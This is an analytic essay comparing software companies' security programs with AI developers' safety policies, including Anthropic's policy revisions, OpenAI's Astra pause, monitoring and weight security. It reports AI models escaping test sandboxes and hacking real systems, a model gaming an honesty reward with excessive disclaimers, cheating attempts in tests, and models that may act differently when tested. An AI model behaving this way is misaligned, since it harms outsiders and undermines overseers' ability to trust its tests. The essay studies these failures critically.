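| Rivals' dangerous models | No reason to accept more risk | May help justify going ahead, with approval from the board and the trust if they play a major role |
| Safeguards for future models | Define each level before reaching it | No fixed list; Anthropic must argue its case |
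| Public risk assessment | Share test results where possible | A full report every three to six months |
| Outside review of Anthropic's reasoning | None required | Required for some reports on highly capable models |

The last two rows are real improvements. Under the old policy, outsiders could learn that a model had passed its tests but had little way to judge whether the tests were good. In the new reports, Anthropic must explain how a model could cause harm, which safeguards are in place and why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk.

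### Criticism of the change

Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. Competition gets more weight in these remarks than in the list of reasons in Anthropic's announcement, though it is discussed at length in the policy itself.

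In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't.

Anthropic followed its own amendment procedure, so in a narrow sense it did not break the policy. It had also warned in an October 2024 footnote that it might lower its requirements if a rival went ahead without equivalent safeguards. But the executive summary still described a firm public commitment, and people who relied on that summary had good reason to feel misled. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause because it expected pausing to put it at a disadvantage, the situation in which such a promise matters most.

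Criticism of Anthropic grew later in the year. On 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement criticized Anthropic for warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cited the February decision. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, from both safety researchers and people who want faster AI development. The statement shows how much trust Anthropic had lost, but it isn't evidence of whether the company's safeguards are better or worse than its rivals'.

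### Four more versions in five months

Anthropic amended the new policy twice in April 2026 and again in May and July. Some changes made it stricter. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers, and Anthropic must disclose when it removes material from the public version. Anthropic also added that its duties do not prevent it from pausing in other situations and that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. That statement reassures readers about Anthropic's intentions but does not commit it to pausing.

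Other changes loosened the company's commitments. In July it stopped promising to show the complete reports to all regular staff and instead promised to show them to at least 200 employees, because some of the material was too sensitive. The rest of the staff get a version with minimal cuts. This slightly weakens an internal check, since employees who have read the full report can object if the public version leaves out something important.

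Anthropic also twice revised its threshold for models that automate AI research. Originally, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant progress in AI's overall capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July, it added that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools sped up research dramatically but other obstacles slowed it by as much, leaving the overall pace of progress unchanged.

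A model that crosses the threshold counts as highly capable, which triggers the duties to delay and, if the public report leaves out important information, a compulsory outside review. If the July wording makes any difference, it makes these requirements apply later. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and that constant progress doesn't qualify. But the company had already found the earlier version of the threshold hard to apply. Two weeks before the February rewrite, it reported that it could rule out a crossing by its model Claude Opus 4.6 only by making more subjective judgments than it would like.

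By April Anthropic had also met two of the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the public list of safety work that goes with the new policy. It had launched a set of ambitious security research projects and finished an internal report on how keeping more data could improve its safeguards. Both goals measure activity rather than results, and they were fairly easy to meet, since starting a project is much easier than getting a result from it.

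### OpenAI's 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The promise was more specific than anything in Bill Gates's 2002 memo.

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who all said it had never received close to the promised amount. The team got its computing power from an ordinary budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for more between budgets. The team published one substantial study, in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but a source said the shortage of computing power had held back its more ambitious ideas.

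The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to their claims, but public statements by Jan Leike, who had led the team with OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever, supported them. When he resigned, Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, daily.dev's summary of an investigation by The New Yorker, gives the team's share as 1–2%.

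The promise was also unclear about timing. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, so that it owed the team 20 over four years. It could have provided five units a year, or one unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the last. Kahn reports that nobody told the team which schedule applied. OpenAI closed the team after ten months, before any date on which it would clearly have missed the target.

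Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of computing power began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever stopped running the team, which lost the only person with enough influence to win arguments over computing power. On their account, the promise depended on a single executive, much as security at Microsoft had depended on attention from the company's leaders. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start, which would mean OpenAI never gave the work the priority it had announced.

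The roughly 25 people still on the team moved to other jobs at OpenAI. Fortune (2024) names eight more researchers who had left the company by August, including cofounder John Schulman. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and promised to keep improving safety work, with more emphasis on testing the models under development. That may have been a defensible change of strategy, but it differed from what OpenAI had promised in 2023.

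### The Preparedness Framework and rivals' models

OpenAI first published its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, in late 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. The 2025 version covers three kinds of dangerous ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and improving AI itself. A model rated High in any of these needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development.

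In the 2025 rewrite, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that before any adjustment it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

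Critics singled out the clause, according to Fortune (2025). One reckless release by the least careful company could give OpenAI a reason to relax its standards, and OpenAI's next release could then give another company the same reason. The conditions limit this risk, especially the duty to announce any change. The clause is also narrower than Anthropic's 2026 policy, because it is an exception to a requirement, whereas Anthropic's policy imposes a binding duty to delay only in certain situations. However, OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions, and "meaningfully" could be read broadly.

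AI Lab Watch's post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version clearly better than the old one, partly because OpenAI took seriously the risk of models misbehaving inside the company. But the post objected that the framework wasn't much of a commitment, because it generally didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

### The pause of August 2026

Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then gradually restored the work. OpenAI separately disclosed on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra, a then unreleased model, had reached the Critical level in hacking. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many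 well-protected systems without a person guiding it.

OpenAI slowed Astra's development, as its framework required. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing one of its models because of the model's hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning (a training stage in which a model learns by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, as were many smaller jobs that did not yet meet the new security rules.

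It used the time to separate its research systems more thoroughly from the internet and to expand monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which a model could use tools. Automated monitors now read a model's reasoning and actions and raise an alarm if the model seems to be attempting something forbidden, such as breaking into a system or stealing data. Staff are supposed to stop the model if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alarm of the most serious kind is false.

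OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It did not quantify either, but it estimated that monitoring requires about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. This is separate from OpenAI's promise to give the Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured. The monitoring figure is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than that promise, because it describes computing power the company was already using.

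OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model Critical and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. That decision came 25 days after the first warning. A version of Astra was on sale by November.

OpenAI's pause is the clearest case of a frontier developer accepting delay for safety, and it came while the company was competing closely with Anthropic and Google. But the pause was short, covered only part of OpenAI's work, and followed a public embarrassment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied it was simply reacting to the break-in. The Astra finding would probably have caused some delay by itself, but the tighter security rules for research were a direct response to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's rivals were also poorly placed to take advantage, at least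 in public, since Anthropic had found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during tests.

OpenAI had not announced a release date for Astra before the pause, so outsiders cannot tell how late the model was. They could see the delays to Windows Server 2003 and Java 8 because those products had published release dates.

### Who decided that Astra was safe

OpenAI set the threshold, ran the main tests and decided that its own safeguards were good enough. Some of its results are encouraging. It tested whether models would repeat the Hugging Face attack by giving them very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to cheat in 56% of the tests when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never tried to.

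A model may behave better in a test than elsewhere if it detects that it is being tested, and these tests imitated an incident OpenAI already knew about. The tests are better evidence that OpenAI fixed one kind of misbehavior than that Astra will stay within its limits in a new situation.

OpenAI also tried to trick Astra into helping with forbidden hacking, using requests designed to get around its training. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for the earlier model. That is a large improvement, but refusals alone would not stop an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. The real danger is lower, because OpenAI also runs separate programs that block misuse and restricts Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to approved users.

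OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework because models were reaching levels it had only imagined when it wrote most of the document in 2023. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its February rewrite. It is reasonable to update a 2023 policy for the models of 2026, and the new monitoring rules are stricter than the old ones. But both companies decided to change their rules just as the rules began to matter, when the companies had the most to gain from making them easier to meet.

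### Scorecards and Google DeepMind

The best-known scorecard for AI developers is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. For the summer 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded seven companies on 33 indicators in six areas, using evidence the institute had collected from public documents and a company questionnaire. The top three grades were a C+ for Anthropic, a C for OpenAI and a C− for Google DeepMind. The panel had to rely largely on what companies disclosed, so a company could raise its grade by publishing more documents. A company can also earn credit for a good framework long before anyone knows whether it will follow it, as Anthropic did for its promise to pause. The institute's later finding about weakened promises to pause is more useful for judging commitments, because it compares what companies promised with what they did.

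Google DeepMind published its policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024. The February 2025 version said that the company's adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic had added its footnote about rivals in October 2024, and OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. By then, all three companies had reserved the option to relax their safeguards if other developers were less careful.

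In March 2025 Google released its new model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to the public about three weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Google said the report came later because the release was experimental. The delay did no known harm, but a safety report is most useful before people start relying on a model. If a company can postpone the report by calling a release experimental, its promise to publish is weak. California's law has since partly fixed this by requiring a report no later than the release.

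Scorecards can do little about secrecy inside the companies. Anthropic's 2026 policy partly addresses this, since reviewers of its risk reports must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their criticisms. But when Anthropic announced the policy, none of its models was advanced enough to require such a review, and it was only running trials.

### Unreleased models and the proposals for shared limits

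On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. The models were far more powerful than the public ones, and both companies had found them hard to control in tests. Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. The Hugging Face break-in supports that point, because the model responsible had not been released.

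Six days later, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits. They argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that people should decide how capable AI may become relative to humans, while competition continues to give customers a choice. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that developers would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

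A shared limit would answer Anthropic's main objection to pausing alone, since no developer would gain by being the only one to continue. It would require a measure of capability that every company could apply in the same way. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, which has usually gone with greater ability in language models.

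Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic cofounder, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A company that had reached the limit could use reinforcement learning to make its model much more capable without changing how well it predicts text. The limit would therefore push developers toward the kind of training that OpenAI had paused in August. Anthropic has itself had trouble defining when a model automates AI research, which suggests that any replacement measure will also be hard to agree on.

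## What the software cases share and how far they apply to AI

All five software companies began their main security programs after attacks or public criticism. They differed in whether they stopped other work, who could hold up a release, and whether an outsider checked the results. The table lists Microsoft's two programs separately.

| Case | Trigger | Did feature work stop? | Who or what could block unsafe work | What the company measured | Outside check | How long the priority lasted |
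|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2002 | Worms | Yes, about two months for Windows | Central security team, if executives backed it | Vulnerabilities, training | None required | SDL still in force, but weaker in the cloud by the mid-2010s |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Theft of officials' email | No | Managers, under an order to choose security | Mostly activity | One government review | Three years so far |
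| Google, from 2009 | Break-in to its network | No | Tools that refused unsafe logins and code | Phished accounts, memory-safety flaws | None required | More than a decade, with a stall |
| Adobe, 2009 | Attacks through PDF files | Partly | Not disclosed | Speed of patches | None required | Three years for quarterly patches; the sandbox stayed |
| Oracle, 2013 | Attacks through Java in browsers | Partly; Java 8 was six months late | Java's own leaders | Little published | FTC, from 2015 | About a year for the delay; browser limits lasted longer |
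| Zoom, 2020 | Intruders in meetings, false encryption claims | Yes, 90 days | Chief executive | Promises kept | FTC-approved assessor until about 2041 | 90 days, then duties under the FTC order |

### What the lasting changes had in common

The companies with stronger security records were not consistently the ones that halted feature work. Zoom halted it for 90 days, but more than a year later its server software still lacked a basic memory defense. Google has some of the best evidence of reduced harm, and it never halted feature work. A halt can clear a backlog and persuade employees that managers are serious about security, but everyone eventually returns to other work.

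Most of the changes that lasted needed little further attention. Windows XP's firewall, Reader's sandbox and Google's security keys kept protecting people after managers had turned to other things. *Building Trust* (2024), a paper on AI safety and security, describes encrypted web connections and digital signatures on software as similar changes across the industry. Free tools made both easy to adopt, which helped them spread widely.

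Security work tended to lapse when people had to keep doing it by hand, with no deadline and nothing to show customers. Microsoft stopped replacing its consumer signing keys, the last groups at Google stayed on the old network for years, and Oracle left old copies of Java on people's computers. Security work also lapsed when a company was trying to catch up with a rival, as Microsoft was in cloud computing.

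Giving security reviewers power over releases probably helped too. Microsoft's reviewers could change Windows Server 2003 before anyone bought it, but they didn't have that power over AD FS, which was already on sale. It is harder to judge whether outside checks help, because the public can't see what Zoom's assessor finds.

Six cases are very few for drawing such lessons. Suppose three of the six programs count as successes, and each program has a 50% chance of having some feature unrelated to success. That feature would still separate the successes from the failures perfectly one time in 32, and someone who checked ten such features would have about a 27% chance of finding at least one that did. The cases are also famous, two come from the same company, and deciding how long a priority lasted takes some judgment.

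Comparisons within a single company are more convincing. Microsoft's key rotation lapsed only where it was manual, and Google's move to its new network stalled, but the moves already made stayed in place. In each case the same company did both kinds of work at about the same time, so differences in wealth or culture are a less likely explanation.

### AI risk has no agreed unit

There are several reasons to doubt that the record of software companies carries over to AI. Still, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) calls cybersecurity an especially rich source of lessons for AI developers, compared with other high-stakes fields such as aviation and nuclear reactor safety.

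In the software cases, people could count vulnerabilities. AI developers have no equivalent of the CVE catalog, which lists publicly known software vulnerabilities. Tori Westerhoff of Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's AI products to find their weaknesses, considers cybersecurity's shared language of risk a model for AI. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that it could not yet specify in much detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that organizations may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

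Software companies could count flaws but still struggled to measure security. Lipner and Howard acknowledged in 2005 that reliable measures were very difficult to devise, and Microsoft relied on substitutes such as the share of engineers trained and the rate at which people found flaws after release. Better evidence came from running the same fuzzing test on three versions of Office and from counting exploited flaws. AI developers can likewise give the same tests to successive models and count incidents. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a legal definition of a "critical safety incident" that includes the theft of a model's weights and malicious changes to them.

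Incident counts are much less useful for rare disasters. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 10% a year, there would still be a 59% chance of five years without one. Microsoft got frequent feedback from worms, but an AI developer can't wait for catastrophes to learn whether its safeguards work. It has to count near misses, such as a model getting out of its test system. Repeated tests are also less reliable for AI than for Office, because a model may detect that it is being tested.

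### Some AI harms cannot be patched

A software company can fix a flaw after release. An AI developer can similarly withdraw a model that runs on its own servers or train it further. During training, it can also go back to an earlier copy of the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview in February 2026. The model had begun to write notes to an imaginary reviewer and was adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty.

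An AI developer cannot change or switch off a copy of the weights that somebody else holds, or take back instructions for a weapon. Software companies face some irreversible harm too. Microsoft could not recover the emails that attackers downloaded in 2023, and its 2025 SharePoint patches did not invalidate keys that attackers had already copied.

Under its Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), Microsoft could ship software with unknown flaws because it could deal with many of them later, in the response phase. AI developers can do the same for small failures, such as a model that gives bad coding advice. But the worst harms from AI could be far greater than those from software flaws, so for the most dangerous abilities developers need to do more of the security work before release, and before anyone has a chance to steal the model.

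### Who suffers the harm

The worms of 2001 hit companies that had bought Microsoft's web server and could switch to another. Many people whom a dangerous AI model might hurt have no such choice. In an August 2026 letter to Anthropic, members of Congress wrote about three cases in which its models had hacked "unsuspecting companies" during tests (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Switching to another AI provider would not have protected those companies, because the harm did not come through a product they had bought.

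This objection is largely right, and the software cases support it. Microsoft in 2001 and Zoom in 2020 faced pressure from customers who could leave. Federal agencies that depended on Microsoft stayed after the 2023 break-in. Google, which would have suffered directly from another intrusion, made some of the most durable changes.

AI developers therefore have a stronger commercial reason to prevent some dangers than others. A developer whose weights are stolen loses a very expensive asset, perhaps to a competitor. If a customer uses its model to attack a stranger, the stranger bears most of the harm unless a court or regulator makes the developer pay.

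### Close rivals

Microsoft had no close rival in desktop software when it halted work on Windows in 2002. Zoom had rivals, but the pandemic was bringing it customers faster than those rivals could take them. The closest match to today's AI developers is Microsoft's cloud business in the 2010s, where managers trying to catch up with Amazon put off security work. That comparison suggests AI companies will find it hard to keep safety first.

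Anthropic's halt in the spring of 2026 is evidence that a company with close rivals can still stop some of its work. In early April its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen the company's defenses, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

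Anthropic did this while competing closely with OpenAI and Google, and before it had discovered the break-ins by its own models. This makes its pause a better precedent for AI than the Windows halt. But AI developers compete mainly on how capable their models are, so pausing product features is less of a sacrifice than pausing the development of new models. Anthropic gives no figure for the cost or any lost sales.

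### Known remedies and open research

In 2002 programmers already knew how to prevent many of the flaws that worms exploited, but nobody yet knows how to make a highly capable AI model reliably do what its developers intend. *Building Trust* adds that successful software security initiatives usually had a defined set of practices that companies could follow without much effect on their products' main features. Making an AI model safer, however, may make it less capable.

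Security was not always easy to separate from features. Adobe left JavaScript enabled in Reader because business customers needed it, and Microsoft didn't want to make its customers log in twice. Known practices also failed to solve some problems, such as the memory-safety flaws that persisted at Microsoft through years of training and code review.

Some causes of dangerous AI behavior also have fairly ordinary remedies. In reinforcement learning, a model practices on simulated tasks called environments. If a flaw in an environment lets the model collect the reward without doing the task, the model can learn to cheat. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month, rebuilt the system that ran the environments, and asked their owners to test and fix them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments and put those back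 into use only after repairs.

This closely resembles the Windows halt, in which people also went back to look for mistakes in what they had built. To learn how much such flaws matter, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. None of the public models Anthropic tested in the same simulations behaved as badly.

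The experiment is good evidence that careful checking can prevent some dangerous behavior. It probably overstates the effect of a few bad environments in an ordinary training run, because Anthropic combined 80 of them. Anthropic also doesn't think cheating explains all misbehavior, including its models' break-ins. A company could fix every environment and still not know whether its model was safe. The software record is therefore a better guide to whether companies will do the safety work they already understand than to whether that work will be enough.

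### Comparisons with nuclear power and aviation

Other industries offer better parallels for harm to outsiders. A reactor accident can hurt people who never bought electricity from the plant, and the operator cannot undo it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that nuclear energy is the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. It acknowledges the objection that nuclear weapons involve central control and physical limits that AI lacks, and responds by comparing AI with civilian power plants instead. This only partly answers the objection, because a power plant is also a large physical object that inspectors can visit, while someone can copy a model's weights to a computer that inspectors don't know about.

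*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Some recommend affirmative safety, a principle from nuclear regulation that requires a developer to show that certain risks are below limits set in advance. Others look at nuclear liability law, which often makes the plant's operator responsible for an accident, limits how much it must pay, and requires insurance or a government guarantee. A similar rule could give AI developers a financial reason to protect people who are not their customers, though a low limit on payments would weaken that incentive.

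The review also covers proposals based on aviation, including a single oversight agency like the US Federal Aviation Administration and a system for investigating accidents and near misses. One recommendation is that AI developers decide ahead of time which events they will report. The choice matters because a law's definition of an incident can leave events out, as California's did with the Hugging Face break-in.

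Critics of the nuclear comparison object that AI has many ordinary uses, and that it is harder to detect, changes faster and depends much more on private companies than nuclear technology does. People also disagree more about its dangers. Hatz replies that a comparison can help even where it fails, because it is useful to learn why a nuclear policy would not work for AI. This is true, but almost any comparison would be useful in that way. Hatz also notes that researchers who study how the nuclear age began have only one case to learn from, fewer than the six software programs.

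Software is a closer match to AI than nuclear power or aviation on most of the critics' points, since private companies write it, change it constantly and face attackers who adapt. The nuclear and aviation literature is more useful for understanding what an outside authority could require.

### Protecting model weights

The software lessons apply almost directly to an AI company's own networks, accounts and stored models. Attackers use many of the same methods whether they want email or model weights, and the same defenses work against them.

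*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts 11 developers whose policies cover the security of model weights. Anthropic has published some of the most detailed information, describing a first set of protections in May 2025 and listing ten notable controls in a February 2026 risk report. Several of those controls address failures that Google or Microsoft had already suffered.

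| Earlier weakness or failure | Control at Anthropic in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| A fake page could capture a Google employee's login code | Physical security keys that work only on the real site |
| Getting past Google's firewall gave fairly easy access to the rest of the network | Sensitive systems isolated from less sensitive ones |
| Attackers used forged login tokens to read email at Microsoft's customers | Sensitive requests from outside approved networks fail, even with valid credentials |
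| A compromised laptop joined Microsoft's network | Only approved devices can log in to systems that hold weights |

Another control relies on the size of the model weights, which take up several terabytes. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its most sensitive systems. If the limit were 10 megabytes a second, for example, copying two terabytes would take more than two days, giving security staff time to notice. A second employee must also approve requests for access to the weights.

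These controls are activity measures, since an outsider can't tell from a list how well they work. Anthropic designed them to stop most criminals and corporate spies, but not government programs that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with similar resources, or sophisticated insiders. Groups connected to the Chinese and Russian governments carried out the worst attacks on Microsoft, so the software cases are a warning about attackers that these controls aren't designed to stop.

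RAND ranks security levels by the attackers they can probably stop. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts frontier developers at about level 3, which should stop criminal syndicates. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the most capable organizations, and level 5 should stop most of their top-priority ones. Anthropic recommends roughly level 4 security for every developer whose AI can automate the work of large research teams. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* found that Google DeepMind's plans also stopped at level 4. *Closing the AI Security Gap* criticizes OpenAI's framework for giving few details of the extra security it requires for the company's most dangerous models.

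The October 2026 version of Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets a goal of completing a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. The company also thinks its AI could automate the work of large research teams as early as the start of 2027. If both dates hold, the models will reach that level several months before Anthropic meets its security goal.

Anthropic has also built a small prototype of research systems cut off from outside networks, mainly to learn how much they would slow people down. In May it postponed the first phase from mid-May to the end of September so that staff could work on more immediate improvements. It finished most of that phase by the new deadline but put little work into physical security. The delay was probably sensible, because basic gaps are easier for attackers to exploit than the lack of a fully isolated network.

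Anthropic had such gaps. A few contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to get a login key and used models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that their access lasted several weeks. As far as that account goes, they did not copy Mythos Preview's weights. As with Microsoft's old test account, the weak point was at the edge of the company's systems.

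Anthropic's spring security effort also did not cover the tests that outside companies ran on its models. In one test environment, someone had left internet access open by mistake, and the models broke into real systems. Microsoft did not have to worry about its software trying to escape from a test, but it knew the danger of trusting a supplier's systems. Anthropic has since asked its outside testers to seal their systems, check them before each test, and monitor the models in real time.

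### A release check based on the Final Security Review

The software lessons apply only partly to making the models themselves safe. A useful test is to translate Microsoft's Final Security Review into a check at an AI developer. Microsoft's *Phase 5* (2012) describes the review in more detail than Lipner and Howard did.

The review took from a few days to six weeks and could not begin until the product team had finished its earlier security milestones. The product could pass, pass with exceptions, or go to higher management. If the security advisor and the team could not agree, the product could not ship unless management settled the dispute. The business executive and the security executive normally got a written report on the risk. A team failed immediately if it falsely claimed to have passed.

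| Part of the check | Microsoft's version | Possible version at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Security staff from outside the product group | Safety staff from outside research and product groups, with outside reviewers |
| When | Four to six weeks before release | Before wide use inside the company, and again before sale |
| Evidence | Threat models, tool results, dismissed bugs | Ways the model could cause harm, full test records, dismissed warnings, problems during training |
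| What it can block | Shipping the product | Internal use, sale, or particular abilities |
| Who settles disputes | Two senior executives | The board, with written reasons for a regulator |

In an invented example, a developer plans to start selling a model on 1 September and gives the reviewers everything in mid-July. The reviewers find that the model tried to leave its test system in four of 2,000 runs, and that staff had dismissed three of the four as faults in the test. When the reviewers repeat those tasks in a sealed system, the model again tries to leave. They also discover that a contractor is using the model without its usual filters.

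The reviewers could require the company to turn the filters on, restrict the model's hacking abilities to approved customers, and keep the model out of automated research until somebody finds the cause of the escapes. The head of product might object that a rival will release its model in August. The board would settle that dispute after the reviewers had written down the risk.

Parts of this arrangement already exist. In 2023 Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint board that reviewed frontier models before release, according to AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023). Both companies stood to profit from the models, so the board was not very independent.

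As an outside reviewer, METR assessed part of an Anthropic risk report. It saw a draft of the company's internal review and five passages that Anthropic left out of the public version, and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR (2026) published its reviews of both the original and updated text, so readers can see what changed. But METR was judging a written argument and had no power to stop a release.

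Any such check depends on the authority of the people who enforce it. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading developers' safety frameworks sometimes don't make clear who decides. A company could also weaken the check by allowing exceptions. Microsoft's procedure barred releases with any known vulnerability, even a minor one, but let teams record unresolved security issues and fix them in the next version. A similar exception at an AI developer could allow the release of a seriously dangerous model.

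Reviewers can also miss a danger because nobody tells them where to look. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not cover the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. The company later found that filters against biological weapons had been off on those platforms. It then raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, The Next Web reports.

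Staff may also dismiss real warnings, as Anthropic's reviewers did with some flawed training environments. The number of warnings makes this hard to avoid. In early 2026 an automated monitor flagged about 10,000 possible problems a week in Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool. Software filtered and summarized them, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full records. AI developers would do well to copy Microsoft's practice of rechecking dismissed bugs, even if they recheck only a random sample of dismissed warnings.

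If a model crosses a threshold, the company may decide that the threshold was wrong. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects developers to do this whenever the crossing seems harmless. He thinks they should usually follow the original rule anyway and accept the downsides. Changing a bad rule is reasonable, but the people who want the release should not be the ones to change it.

The biggest weakness of a check that applies only to products for sale may be that it misses models used only inside the company. Under *Previous goals*, Anthropic could temporarily use a new model internally before its audit was complete, and expected to do so. According to thezvi, by summer 2026 Anthropic had a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that it meant only for internal use.
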